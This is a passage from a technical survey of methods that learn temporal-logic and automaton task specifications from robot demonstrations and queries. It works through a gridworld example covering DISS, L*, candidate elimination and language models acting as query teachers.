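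The pruning rule is safe only if the prior doesn't favour more permissive candidates. The 2018 method meets this condition because its prior is uniform. In the earlier example, five demonstrations favoured the drying rule over the plain task by 32 to 1. If the plain task had started out 100 times as probable because it is shorter, it would still be the more probable candidate after the demonstrations, but the search would have skipped it.

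The rule can also fail under the causal model that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia introduced in 2019. In their test with six demonstrations, "avoid lava" had a relative log-likelihood of −22, while "anything is allowed" had 0, although both appear to accept all six. The stricter specification scored far worse because the causal model also accounts for how the robot moved.

### When the true task is outside the class

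Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, object that templates limit the tasks a robot can learn. Their method searches for free-form formulas with a genetic algorithm. It starts mostly with formulas that have a single temporal operator, then swaps, removes and inserts parts. A formula scores well if it rejects many of the trajectories from the learner's earlier policies, but scores zero if it rejects any demonstration. Cho and colleagues report fewer constraint violations than competing methods on four simulated tasks.

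Such a search can find formulas that no template covers, but it can't show that it has found the best one. A single failed demonstration would also make it reject the true rule. The method still relies on prior assumptions, since it penalises large formulas.

Some restriction is necessary because a learner that prefers the strictest candidate would otherwise choose the one that accepts only the recorded traces. The 2018 search found the drying rule partly because its grammar couldn't express five particular paths through the grid. So the choice of candidate class determines how the learner generalises as well as how long it takes.

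The three LTL patterns are a reasonable choice for many robot tasks. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) also uses temporal logic to combine ordering, eventual achievement and avoidance when translating spoken or written instructions for robots. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) still cites the 2018 template method as an example of learning from demonstrations. But the evidence comes from small problems. An anonymous reviewer of *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* called its experiments far too simple and saw little sign that the method would scale to the multi-stage tasks that motivated it.

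Even the drying rule doesn't fit any of the three patterns. The ordering pattern can express "don't recharge before visiting a brown tile", but only as a rule for the whole episode. The rule can't start to apply when the robot falls into the water, because the formula checks its condition at the first step.

The 2018 grammar has the same problem if we remove S. Each remaining rule looks at one tile at a time, so it can only say that every tile the robot visits must have certain colours, or that at least one must. What the learner adds to "recharge and avoid lava" then depends on what the five robots happened to do:

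- If none of them touched water or a drying tile, it adds "never touch blue or brown".
- If all of them got wet and dried off, it adds either "visit a blue tile" or "visit a brown tile", whichever random moves achieve less often.
- If three got wet and dried off while two went straight to a recharge tile, it will usually add nothing. Suppose random moves fulfil the plain task 10 per cent of the time and also visit a brown tile 3 per cent of the time. The plain task then scores 2.3, and the version that requires brown scores only 1.4, because two demonstrations violate it.

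In the last case, the plain task accepts all five demonstrations and has the best score in the class, so the user cannot tell from the result that a rule is missing. A likelihood based on planning could reveal the problem, because the detours to the brown tile would still be improbable under the plain task.

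## Can the demonstrations themselves steer the search?

If a detour is improbable under the plain task, the learner can identify the improbable move, which suggests what the task is missing. Many searches don't take advantage of this. They use the demonstrations only to score candidates, not to choose the next one. Enumeration by size, for instance, tries the same small automata in the same order regardless of where the robot went.

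### Changing formulas at random

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses genetic programming to search for LTL formulas. The program keeps a population of formulas and makes new ones by swapping parts between them or changing parts at random. It rates each formula by its number of nodes and its "violation cost". The violation cost is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from a trace to make it satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. Under a good formula, the demonstrator's violation cost is well below that of an agent moving at random.

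The researchers computed this cost in two ways, from what happened and from what the agent's actions could be expected to achieve. In their first test, an agent tried at every step to reach a good state, but each attempt had only a 1 per cent chance of success. With the cost based on what happened, 18 of 20 runs returned only the formula "always false", which no trace can satisfy. With the cost based on the expected results of the actions, all 20 runs found the right formula, "always good".

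The second test used a simulated vacuum cleaner with 77 states. With the action-based cost, a run of 50 generations of 100 formulas took about nine hours. No run returned the formula that had produced the demonstrations. The program generated that formula, but a simpler one scored better on both measures, so the failure came from the scoring rather than the search.

Kasenberg and Scheutz call the running time their method's major drawback, and point out that it works only on the syntax of formulas and might be faster if it used their meaning. In the gridworld, for example, replacing "brown" with "blue" in the drying rule changes only one node, but it gives G(blue → (¬yellow U blue)), which every trace satisfies, so the rule no longer excludes anything. A program that has found the plain task must add a formula with seven nodes to get the drying rule. There are 511,744 formulas of that size,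 and random changes do not favour the right one.

### Counterexamples from near-optimal behaviour

A learner can do better if it assumes the demonstrator is efficient. Suppose a robot completes its task by the shortest path it can. If the learner finds a shorter path that also satisfies the current candidate, the candidate must be wrong, because otherwise the robot would have taken that path. The learner can then treat the shorter path as a negative example.

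Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) use this idea in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. Their demonstrator minimises a cost function that the learner knows only partly, while satisfying an unknown LTL formula. The method uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which the best solution of a constrained optimisation problem normally has to meet, to help work out the parameters of the propositions, such as where a region lies. A search guided by counterexamples finds the formula's logical structure. Chou and colleagues prove that the search is complete, meaning it finds a formula consistent with the demonstrations if there is one. They report better results than competing methods on a seven-jointed robot arm and a quadrotor.

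The method allows somewhat inefficient demonstrations, but they must all succeed. It also requires a deterministic world, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note when comparing it with their own method. In the gridworld, wind can make a robot fail, and a long path may be a sensible way to avoid a risk.

### Where a path leaves the recording

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues proposed Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS) for such worlds in 2021. It also generates labelled examples, but chooses them by their effect on the likelihood. In each round, it proposes an automaton, computes how an agent with that task would behave, finds where the demonstrations depart from this behaviour, and changes the label on one path that the robot could have taken instead. A DFA solver then searches for automata that fit the new label.

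To find the right path, DISS first merges the demonstrations into a prefix tree. At some nodes of this tree the robot chooses a move, and at others a gust of wind either occurs or doesn't. Any other path the robot might have followed leaves the tree at a node called the path's pivot. The shortcut "blue, yellow" has its pivot at the water, where the robot turned towards the brown tile instead.

The pivot value of a node sums up everything that could happen after leaving the tree there. It uses the values V and Q from the causal model, which measure how promising a history or an action is for an agent with the candidate task:

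- where the robot chooses, the pivot value is ln Σ e^(Q(h, a)), summed over the actions a that no demonstration takes after the history h;
- where the world responds, it is the average of V over the outcomes that no demonstration contains, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, suppose three actions are available, each with a Q of 1, and the demonstration takes one of them. The pivot value is then ln(2e), or about 1.69, and the agent takes the recorded action with probability e/(e + 2e) = 1/3.

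The pivot values determine the probability of every recorded move. A candidate may accept billions of paths, but it affects the likelihood of a single 15-step demonstration through at most 31 numbers, one for each node. These numbers can change gradually even though automata can't, so the surprise has a gradient:

∂(surprise)/∂Vₖ = Σ nᵢⱼ · (pᵢₖ − pⱼₖ).

Here Vₖ is the pivot value of node k. The sum runs over the recorded moves from a node i to a node j, and nᵢⱼ is the number of demonstrations that contain the move. The term pᵢₖ is the probability that an agent at node i, pursuing the current candidate, follows the tree to k and leaves it there. The formula therefore compares the chance of leaving the tree at k just before and just after each recorded move.

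If the gradient is positive, a lower pivot value would make the demonstrations less surprising. Removing a path from a specification lowers the value at that path's pivot, and adding one raises it, as long as the agent's assumed rationality stays the same. This gives the sign rule:

- if the gradient at k is positive, take a path that leaves at k and that the candidate accepts, and mark it negative;
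- if the gradient is negative, take a path that leaves at k and that the candidate rejects, and mark it positive.

The first kind of label makes the robot's choices look better by making the alternatives worse. The second makes its choices look less risky by adding ways to succeed if something unplanned happens. *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte's 2022 thesis) observes that these two effects oppose each other, which helps prevent overfitting. The 2018 likelihood had only the first effect, so it scored the strictest candidate highest.

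### One round on the gridworld

Suppose the learner knows that the robot must recharge and avoid lava, and its first candidate is this plain task. To keep the numbers simple, cut the earlier recording down to two moves: the attempted move left that ends in the water, and a move from there to a brown tile. An agent with the plain task would make the first move half the time and, as in the earlier example, choose the brown tile only one time in twenty. The nodes then have these gradients:

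| Node | How a path can leave there | Chance of leaving, once there | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Another move | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Response to the first move | No gust | 0.97 | −0.48 |
| Water | Another move | 0.95 | +0.94 |
| Response to the second move | A gust | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| End of the recording | Any continuation | 1.00 | −0.92 |

Before the robot moved in the water, its chance of leaving the tree there was 0.95. Afterwards the chance was zero, so that move contributes +0.95. The first move, going left, contributes about −0.01 because it made the robot slightly more likely to fall into the water and leave the tree there.

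The gradient is largest at the water, and it is positive there. The learner therefore uses its policy for the plain task to sample a path that leaves the demonstration at the water and that the plain task accepts. This path is likely to be the direct route to a recharge tile, with colours "blue, yellow", and the learner marks it negative. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also found that the gradient was positive and largest at this point on the full map, with 15 steps.

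The solver now looks for small automata that reject "blue, yellow". The rule "recharge, and avoid both lava and water" needs three states and three transitions that change the state, fewer than the drying rule's four and six. Under this smaller rule, the robot can no longer succeed once it is in the water, so all four moves are equally likely. If the learner draws this rule next, the surprise of the detour falls from ln 20, about 3.0, to ln 4, about 1.4.

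The water still has the largest gradient, at about 0.74. But this candidate rejects every path through the water, so the learner has no accepted path to mark negative and tries another pivot, the end of the recording. The gradient there is about −0.73, so the learner needs a rejected continuation to mark positive. Continuations that touch lava or never recharge don't qualify, because no specification in the candidate class accepts them. The learner could choose the walk from the brown tile to a recharge tile, which would make "blue, brown, yellow" a positive example.

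These two labels still allow "visit a drying tile before recharging", a rule with four states but only four transitions. The negative gradient after the first move can eliminate it. Without the gust, the robot could have gone straight to a recharge tile, so marking "yellow" as positive makes its first move look more sensible. The smallest automaton in the class that fits all three labels has the drying rule, except that a robot that recharges while wet can dry off and try again.

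### Recovering from wrong guesses

None of these labels comes from a teacher, so any of them may be wrong. The gradient describes the effect of a small change in one pivot value, while a new automaton can change many of them a lot. Reducing surprise alone would also overfit. DISS therefore uses the gradient only to suggest labels, and judges each candidate φ by the weighted total of length and surprise from the Bayesian formulation, here called its energy (lower is better):

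U(φ) = size(φ) + w · surprise(φ).

The paper sets the weight w to 1. The thesis instead multiplies the size by 1/50, which gives surprise 50 times as much weight.

The search is a form of simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate in order to escape from a dead end. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The solver lists up to 20 small automata that fit the current labels, and the learner draws one at random, favouring the smaller ones.
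2. The learner computes the policy for this automaton, and from it the energy.
3. If the energy is lower than the current candidate's, the learner keeps the new automaton. If it is higher by an amount Δ, the learner keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls as the search goes on. Otherwise it discards the automaton along with the label that led to it.
4. If it kept the automaton, it picks a pivot and adds one new label. A new label overrides an older one that contradicts it.

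Every ten iterations, the search resets to the labels that produced one of the best candidates so far. The thesis version resets every 30 iterations and also drops old labels at random, so a label lasts only if the learner keeps arriving at it.

The temperature starts at about 100 and falls by one per iteration. In another version of their paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues plot energies between 11 and 30 for the best candidates. The search would keep a candidate whose energy is 10 higher about 90 per cent of the time at iteration 5, 82 per cent at iteration 50 and 40 per cent at iteration 90. Annealing therefore rejects few candidates for most of a run, and the labels and resets are the main influences on the search.

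### A misprint in the sampling formula

The paper says that the learner should favour pivots with large gradients, but the formula it prints makes the probability of choosing pivot k proportional to

exp(−|gₖ|/β),

where gₖ is the gradient and β is a constant, set to 1/500 in the experiments. The minus sign favours small gradients. In the example above, the learner would almost always pick the response to the second move, where the gradient is only −0.03, and would hardly ever question the shortcut.

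Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis prints the formula without the minus sign. With that version, the learner is more than 1,000 times as likely to choose the water as the end of the recording, and it almost never chooses any other pivot. The thesis also reports that the search tended to get worse as β rose and the choice of pivot became more random. That would be odd if small gradients were the right ones to follow, so the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint.

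The pseudocode has two more slips, both in the paper and in the thesis. It resets to the candidate with the highest energy instead of one with low energy. The test for keeping a worse candidate is reversed, so the search would keep it with probability 1 − e^(−Δ/T). The text is a better guide for implementing DISS.

### Two experiments on one map

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on the 8x8 gridworld, using the full task with the drying rule. In the "monolithic" experiment, the learner had two complete, unlabelled demonstrations and could return any DFA over the four colours. In one demonstration, the robot went directly to a recharge tile. In the other, it fell into the water and dried off before recharging. In the "incremental" experiment, the learner had only the second demonstration, cut off before the robot recharged, but it was given the requirements to recharge and avoid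 lava.

The researchers compared DISS with two baselines. The first enumerated DFAs in order of size, skipping any that rejected the demonstrations. The second was DISS with pivots chosen at random. It kept the sign rule, so the comparison isolates the benefit of choosing pivots by gradient size.

DISS found more probable DFAs than either baseline within the same number of iterations. In the incremental experiment, it needed fewer than six iterations to find a probable DFA. In the monolithic experiment, the energy dropped sharply at about iteration 15, when DISS found the rule that a robot cannot recover from touching lava. Both of the best DFAs contained the rule that a robot must dry off between touching water and recharging.

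The differences in running time were smaller:

| Experiment | DISS | Random pivots | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| Incremental | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

DISS took less than half as long as enumeration in the incremental experiment, but only 12 per cent less time in the monolithic one. Planning, which took up most of the running time, needed 4 to 10 seconds per new DFA in the thesis. DISS often returns to a DFA it has already scored, while enumeration always tries a new one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore compare the methods by iterations, arguing that running times would overstate DISS's advantage. But running time matters more to a user waiting for the answer.

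The thesis repeated the experiments with several values of β and took the median of five runs for each. With low values, DISS reached its best DFA after 10 to 30 iterations in the monolithic experiment. In the incremental experiment, it typically needed only one or two, compared with 13 for enumeration. The first reset comes only at iteration 30, so annealing and resets can't have contributed much to this quick success, and the first label or two must have been enough.

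These results show that a surprising move can lead the learner to the missing rule very quickly. They don't show how often this happens, because both experiments use the same map, the same true task and nearly the same demonstrations. The recording in the incremental experiment also points to the drying rule about as clearly as a demonstration could, because it includes a fall into the water right beside an open route to a recharge tile.

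The researchers also built both baselines themselves, as stand-ins for earlier methods. This was reasonable because other tools search different candidate classes, so a direct comparison would have confused the speed of the search with the choice of class. But the experiments don't show whether DISS would beat a well-developed tool on that tool's own problems.

Some manual choices also narrowed the search. The program removed white tiles from the labelled examples and merged repeated colours, so "blue, blue, brown" became "blue, brown". The researchers report that the random-pivot baseline needed this preprocessing. The preprocessing also biases the learner against tasks that involve counting, such as "cross exactly two water tiles in a row". In the thesis's incremental experiment, the learner received two positive examples. The thesis also added a rule that the proposed DFA forbids any colour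 that occurs only in negative examples, which makes it much easier to learn that lava is fatal.

The best DFAs also differed from the true task in what they accepted after the robot reached one tile. On this map, with 15 steps, reaching that tile effectively ended the episode, so the learner had no evidence about what should happen afterwards. Many of the competing DFAs had exactly the same energy.

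### When two actions do the same thing

DISS assumes that any two actions available in the same state have different effects. This assumption fails when a robot in a corner stays where it is whether it pushes against the left wall or the bottom one. If the recording shows it pushing left, the prefix tree treats pushing down as a departure, although both actions have the same effect.

The two actions must then have equal probabilities, so the recorded one can't have a probability above one half, even under the true task. The recorded push therefore contributes at least +0.5 to the gradient at this node, however sensible it was. If it is the last move of a successful demonstration, the learner is likely to sample the other push, find that the candidate accepts the resulting path, and label that path negative. The path has the same colours as the demonstration, so the learner has in effect labelled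 the demonstration a failure too. A later iteration may correct the label, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that such mistakes can seriously degrade performance.

To prevent this, the paper proposes to start by treating all actions at each step as equivalent, which makes the prefix tree a single chain without pivots. The learner separates two actions only when some candidate it has already tried gives them different values. The plain task, for instance, gives different values to the detour and the shortcut, so the learner would separate them at once. It would never separate the two pushes, because they have the same value under every specification. However, two actions stay merged if they differ only under candidates the learner hasn't tried yet, so it can miss a useful pivot for a while. The paper gives no experimental results for this repair.

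A related problem can arise even when all actions differ. The solver receives only colours, so two different routes across white tiles to a recharge tile both become "yellow". If the robot took one of them, the learner might sample the other and mark "yellow" negative, which would make every direct recharge a failure. The repair doesn't help, because the two routes pass through different cells and can have different values. A known positive example would help, because DISS never adds a label that no candidate could fit along with the examples it already has.

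### Building on the search

DISS needs only a planner that supplies probabilities for the recorded moves and a solver that finds specifications from labelled examples, so either part can be replaced. Lauffer and colleagues used a solver that returns several small automata, and *L\*LM* combines the search with a language model. The planner is harder to replace. The DISS paper names faster planners that don't need a model of the world as the most important next step.

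Vazquez-Chanlatte also used DISS to choose demonstrations for teaching. His program starts with demonstrations of a known task and runs DISS on them to find other tasks a learner might infer. It then changes the demonstrations so they stay probable under the true task but become surprising under the others, and repeats the process. He tried this on five gridworld tasks, with two demonstrations for each.

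When the simulated robot just carried out its task, the recordings generally showed which colours it had to visit or avoid, but gave little evidence for conditional rules such as drying off. The teaching program often chose episodes in which the wind pushed the robot onto a tile that triggered such a rule, so that its reaction revealed the rule. The recordings for one task with two conditional rules were still complicated enough that a viewer would need some thought to interpret them.

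## Can asking questions replace searching?

DISS has to guess the labels of untried paths. If a teacher is available, the learner can ask for them with membership queries, which each ask whether a given trace fulfils the specification. A teacher's 43 labels were enough to determine the gridworld automaton without a search, but the teacher had to know the automaton to choose which traces to label. Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, published in 1987, lets the learner find suitable traces itself.

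### Filling in a table

L\* records the answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a trace and each column to a continuation, and the cell where they meet holds the verdict on the trace followed by the continuation. Some of the traces stand for the states found so far. The rest extend these by one colour, to show where each transition leads. Traces with different rows must lead to different states. Before it can read off an automaton, the learner needs the table to be:

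- closed, meaning that every one-colour extension has the same row as some recorded state (otherwise it leads to a state the learner hasn't recorded yet);
- consistent, meaning that if two recorded traces have the same row, adding the same colour to both gives equal rows again (otherwise they are different states that the present columns fail to separate).

In the form that *A Categorical Framework for Learning Generalised Tree Automata* (2020) sets out, L\* learns the drying rule like this:

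1. It starts with the empty trace as the only state and no continuation. The teacher rejects the empty trace, "red", "blue" and "brown", but accepts "yellow". The row for "yellow" matches no state, so the learner records it as a second state and asks about its four extensions, which the teacher accepts.
2. The table now gives a two-state automaton that accepts every trace containing yellow. The learner submits it in an equivalence query, which asks whether a proposed automaton is the right one. The teacher says no and has to supply a counterexample, such as "blue, yellow".
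3. The learner adds "blue" and "blue, yellow" to the recorded traces. Both have the same row as the empty trace, but a recharge succeeds after the empty trace and fails after "blue". The table is therefore inconsistent, and the learner adds the column "yellow".
4. "Blue" and "blue, yellow" still have equal rows. Drying off and recharging succeeds after the first but not after the second, so the learner adds the column "brown, yellow".

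The four states now have four different rows, and the teacher answers the second equivalence query with yes. The learner has found the same three continuations as the well-informed teacher. It has also asked about the same number of different traces, 43, though the two sets differ slightly.

The number of questions stays small for larger automata too. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, proves this for a version of the learner that never gives two states the same row. Different rows correspond to different states of the true automaton, so if it has n states, the learner can't record more than n. Each counterexample reveals at least one more state, so n equivalence queries are enough. With k colours, filling the table takes at most n²(k + 1) membership queries, or 12,500 for 50 states and four colours. For each counterexample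 of length ℓ, the learner also needs about log₂ ℓ queries to find the step where its automaton goes wrong, which is about four for a 15-step trace. The exact solvers for fixed samples reached their limits at state counts in the teens or low twenties, even with only two symbols.

This doesn't contradict the proof that finding the smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard. In the reduction from graph colouring, the examples leave most combinations of a vertex symbol and an edge symbol unlabelled, and the hard part is to label them so that the automaton needs few states. A teacher with a particular automaton in mind has already labelled them and so has chosen a colouring, which L\* can recover by asking questions. L\* then returns the smallest automaton for the teacher's specification, though a smaller one may still fit the original examples.

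### The question only an expert can answer

L\* avoids the search by giving the teacher a harder job. To answer an equivalence query, a person would have to compare an automaton with their intentions over infinitely many traces and find a mistake if there is one. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) concedes that expecting this of a domain expert may be unreasonable.

The learner can't do without equivalence queries. Suppose the robot must touch ten tiles in one exact order of colours, and every other trace fails. An automaton with 12 states can check this. But with four colours and membership queries alone, the learner may have to try all 4¹⁰ sequences, about a million, because each "no" rules out only one. A result of Angluin's implies that equivalence queries answered with a bare yes or no wouldn't help. They help here when each "no" comes with a counterexample. If the learner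 proposes the automaton that accepts nothing, the only counterexample is the correct sequence, so the teacher has to give it.

Random testing can stand in for the equivalence query. The learner draws traces from some distribution, has the teacher label them, and treats any disagreement with its automaton as a counterexample. If it uses

(ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2) / ε

traces for its i-th test, the chance that it ever accepts an automaton with an error rate above ε is at most δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first two tests take 37 and 44 traces. With an ε of 0.001, which a rarely tested drying rule may require, they take about 3,700 and 4,400.

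Even membership queries can be awkward. Angluin gives the example of a program that needs a doctor's opinion on an X-ray with particular features and would first have to produce a realistic image. In the gridworld, 13 of the 43 traces begin with yellow, so in those queries the learner is asking what the robot may do after it has finished.

### Asking where two candidates disagree

Candidate elimination needs no equivalence queries. The learner finds two small automata that fit the labels so far, picks a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks the teacher about it. For the two three-state automata that tied on the five labelled gridworld traces, the learner could ask about "blue, brown". Either answer rules out at least one of the two, and the learner adds the new label and repeats. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al.) describes this as a folk method for turning any algorithm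 that learns from a fixed sample into one that asks questions.

This method still requires search, because a SAT solver has to find two consistent automata in every round. The questions only reduce the number of labels needed, but the reduction can be large, because each answer eliminates every candidate that disagrees with it, not just one of the solver's two. Of the 2³⁶ four-state tables, exactly half accept the empty trace, so either answer about it eliminates half of them. If the teacher rejects it, three-eighths of the remaining tables accept "yellow", so asking about that trace still splits them fairly evenly. If every question halved the candidates, 36 questions would be enough to single out one table, and no more than 34 would be needed to identify its behaviour, since the tables include renamed copies that never disagree. Random examples needed about 280 labels just to reach 90 per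 cent accuracy.

Such even splits aren't always available, as the ten-colour sequence shows. Angluin describes an alternative that uses equivalence queries. The learner proposes the set of traces that a majority of the remaining candidates accept, so any counterexample rules out at least half of those candidates. But this set may not correspond to any candidate, and computing it by listing the candidates is impractical for most classes. At one bit per table, a list of the four-state tables would take 8 gigabytes and the five-state ones about 380 terabytes. *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) gives an algorithm that proposes only actual candidates. If the teacher draws counterexamples at random from a known distribution, the algorithm needs at most log₂ N queries on average for N candidates.

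### Distinguishing queries for temporal logic

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies candidate elimination to LTL on finite traces. The learner enumerates every formula up to a given size, apart from some redundant ones, and keeps those that fit the labels as candidates. It takes the smallest as its hypothesis and compares it with another candidate. To find a trace on which the two disagree, it first scans up to 5,000 short traces. If none works, it searches breadth first, tracking what each formula still requires after every step. The teacher labels the trace it finds, and the learner deletes every candidate that disagrees with the label. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the other candidate without asking the teacher.

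If the true formula is in the class and the learner compares its hypothesis with every rival, it ends with a formula equivalent to the true one. The proven limit on the number of questions is weak, at one fewer than the number of non-equivalent formulas, because each question might eliminate only one. The learner needed far fewer when Roy and Huang tested it on 36 target formulas, 20 with arbitrary traces and 16 in small simulated worlds. It started from ten labelled traces and identified every target in every run, with an average of 6.2 further questions for arbitrary traces and 2.5 in the simulated worlds.

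For the largest targets, with seven nodes, the learner generated up to 5.1 million formulas. It needed 20.9 labels on average, including the first ten, and took about eight seconds. Repeatedly halving 5.1 million candidates until one remained would take 23 questions, but many of the formulas are equivalent, so the ideal number is lower. Choosing the rival whose trace split the candidates most evenly only reduced the average from 16.2 labels to 15.7 on arbitrary traces, which suggests that almost any disagreement between two small formulas is a good question.

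Time and memory are the tighter limits. In the one run that Roy and Huang report, raising the maximum formula size from eight nodes to nine produced 31.4 million formulas. The run took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. They count a negated proposition as one node, so the drying rule has six nodes and the full gridworld task has twelve. Searching for the rule is feasible, but at the same rate of growth the full task would require storing roughly ten billion formulas. The learner was also given the size of each target formula to within one node.

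The final check is hard to replace with a shortcut. When the learner compared its hypothesis with only three rivals per round, it often stopped too early because all three were equivalent to the hypothesis. Random testing on arbitrary traces caught all 44 of these failures within 60 tests. In the simulated worlds, where the tests were random walks, it caught only 3 of 135 failures within 60 tests and 21 within 300. The wrong formulas it missed disagreed with the true ones on at most 0.2 per cent of random walks.

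The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language. The learner might ask whether something required is missing, and the teacher might reply that every pickup must lead to a delivery. Using correct hints to restrict the candidates reduced the number of questions by up to 16 per cent, but restricting them with incorrect hints lowered the success rate from 100 per cent to between 54 and 74 per cent. When the learner used hints only to decide which rival to try first, incorrect hints did almost no harm. The teacher in all these tests was a program that evaluated the true formula. Roy and Huang leave human users, wrong labels and the translation of hints by a language model to future work.

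### A language model as the teacher

A person who doesn't want to label dozens of traces may be willing to describe the task in a few sentences. In L\*LM, a language model reads this description and answers the membership queries. Unlike the models that propose programs, it doesn't write the specification. When Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues asked the model for a whole automaton, the structure it produced seemed random and had little to do with the task. Questions about single traces were easier for the model.

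A grammar restricts the model's output to free-text reasoning followed by "yes", "no" or "unsure". If the model answers "unsure", candidate elimination ignores the question and asks another. In each round, DISS gives the learner further labels from the demonstrations. The learner then asks the model a fixed number of questions and returns an automaton, which DISS evaluates by its energy. The demonstrations can thus supply information missing from the text, and the text can rule out automata that the demonstrations allow.

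The experiment used the gridworld with two demonstrations. The model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and the learner could ask it between 0 and 32 questions per round. The prompt contained either all three rules or only those about lava and recharging, with "unknown" in place of the drying rule. The researchers also tried L\* instead of candidate elimination, and compared runs with and without the "unsure" option. They found that:

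- without any questions, DISS did not reach the energy of the true automaton before the rounds ran out, and more questions generally led to lower energies;
- even with all three rules in the prompt, it took 5 to 15 rounds to find a good automaton;
- leaving out the drying rule made little difference to candidate elimination but set L\* back considerably;
- allowing "unsure" improved the results, especially for L\*;
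- candidate elimination did as well as L\* or better throughout, and L\* often stopped just short of the true automaton's energy.

Many runs returned exactly the right automaton. Others returned variants that the demonstrations and the map could hardly tell apart from it.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues conclude from the second result that the text alone is not enough. That is true of this setup, but the three rules do describe the task, so a reliable reader would not need demonstrations to learn it. The extra rounds may be due more to the model, which dates from 2023, and the budget than to the text. Some of the 32 questions were spent on random traces, and even with ideal questions it might take 34 answers to identify one four-state automaton. In the experiment's accompanying transcript, none of the seven questions has water before a recharge, so none tests the drying rule. The model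 usually checks only one rule in each reply.

More recent methods still don't rely entirely on the model's answers. In *CEDAR* (2026), a language model answers membership queries about tasks for an embodied agent, and a learner called CAPAL, published the same year, reconciles contradictory answers. Instead of an equivalence query, the agent follows a shortest path through the learned automaton to an accepting state. A trace becomes a counterexample if the automaton accepts it but the agent hasn't reached its goal, or if no accepting path remains. This catches the model's consistent mistakes, provided the environment shows whether the agent succeeded. But it tests only the paths the agent takes, so an automaton without the drying rule would pass on a map where the shortest route to a recharge tile avoids water.

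### What one wrong answer does

Suppose a teacher answers every question about the drying rule correctly, except that it wrongly rejects "brown, brown, yellow". The row for "brown" then no longer matches the row for a dry robot, so L\* adds a fifth state. If it receives further counterexamples, it ends up with eight. An automaton has to recognise a trace from its first symbol to its last to treat it as an exception, so a single false label on a trace of k symbols can add as many as k + 1 states.

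Errors of this kind are likely because L\* asks so many questions. If each answer is wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 43 are right in only 11 per cent of runs. Asking every question five times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 95 per cent, but requires 215 questions. Repetition doesn't help if the teacher has misunderstood the task, because it will give the same wrong answer each time.

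Candidate elimination is less exposed. It has to fit false labels too, but it only asks about traces on which two small automata disagree, so fewer of its questions are irrelevant. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues explain its advantage over L\* in this way. L\* needs a verdict for every cell of its table, including many that hardly matter to the task, and each is another opportunity for the model to invent an answer. Their version of L\* also treated "unsure" as "no", which turns an honest admission into a possible false label. (They knew of no version of L\* that could handle such answers, but some do exist.)

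A missing answer is easier to cope with than a false one. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* proves that efficient learning is still possible when the teacher can't answer a constant fraction of the questions, although the proof concerns simple logical formulas without negation rather than automata. False answers do the most damage to a learner that deletes every candidate they contradict. Roy and Huang's method does this, so the first false answer would permanently delete the true formula. In L\*LM, the demonstrations offer some protection, because an automaton that grows to fit a false answer has a higher energy unless it also explains the robot's moves better.

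## When does behaviour determine the specification?

A search that considers every candidate and scores each one exactly can still end in a tie. If the gridworld's only lava is in the top right corner and the robot starts next to a recharge tile in the bottom left, it will go straight to the tile whether or not it must avoid lava. If the robot is a perfect planner, no number of these recordings will reveal the lava rule. Recordings of a fallible robot give only slight evidence. If the rule makes each recorded episode 0.1 per cent more probable, the learner needs about 4,600 episodes to overcome a prior of 100 to 1 in favour of the shorter specification.

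With fewer episodes, the learner's own preferences determine whether the inferred specification includes the lava rule. A prior that favours short specifications excludes it, while the 2018 likelihood includes it because random moves satisfy the stricter task less often.

### Why different specifications tie

Some tied candidates are logically equivalent, such as F yellow and F F yellow, or two automata that differ only in their state names. The user can choose either one.

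Other candidates differ, but only on traces that can't occur in the environment. Suppose brown tiles surround every recharge tile. A wet robot then always dries off before it recharges, so the plain task "recharge and avoid lava" accepts the same traces as the full task among those possible on this map. A learner can check whether two tasks match in this way by tracking the robot's cell together with the state of each automaton. With 64 cells, four states for the full task and three for the plain one, there are 64 × 4 × 3 = 768 combinations. If the robot can't reach any combination in which one automaton accepts and the other rejects, no recording from this map can distinguish the two tasks.

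The lava in the corner is different because the robot could walk there. The two specifications classify some possible traces differently but lead to the same or nearly the same policy. The learner has to plan for both candidates and compare the results to discover this.

When two specifications tie only because of the map, the choice between them matters once someone uses the specification on another map. If lava lay on the shortest route there, a robot with the shorter specification would walk through it.

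### How actions reveal memory

More demonstrations can settle some doubts but not others. To find out which ones remain, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, start from a learner that already knows the agent's whole policy. The agent is pursuing an unknown reward machine, whose states they call nodes to distinguish them from the states of the environment. The learner sees the environment's states and their labels, but neither the rewards nor the nodes. (In the gridworld every cell needs a label, so white counts as a fifth colour.)

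The agent's choice depends on its cell s and the current node u. Since the learner can't see u, it uses the sequence of labels σ that the agent has passed through. For every cell and every sequence that can lead there, the prefix tree policy gives the probability of each action a:

π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, u_σ),

where u_σ is the node that the machine reaches after reading σ.

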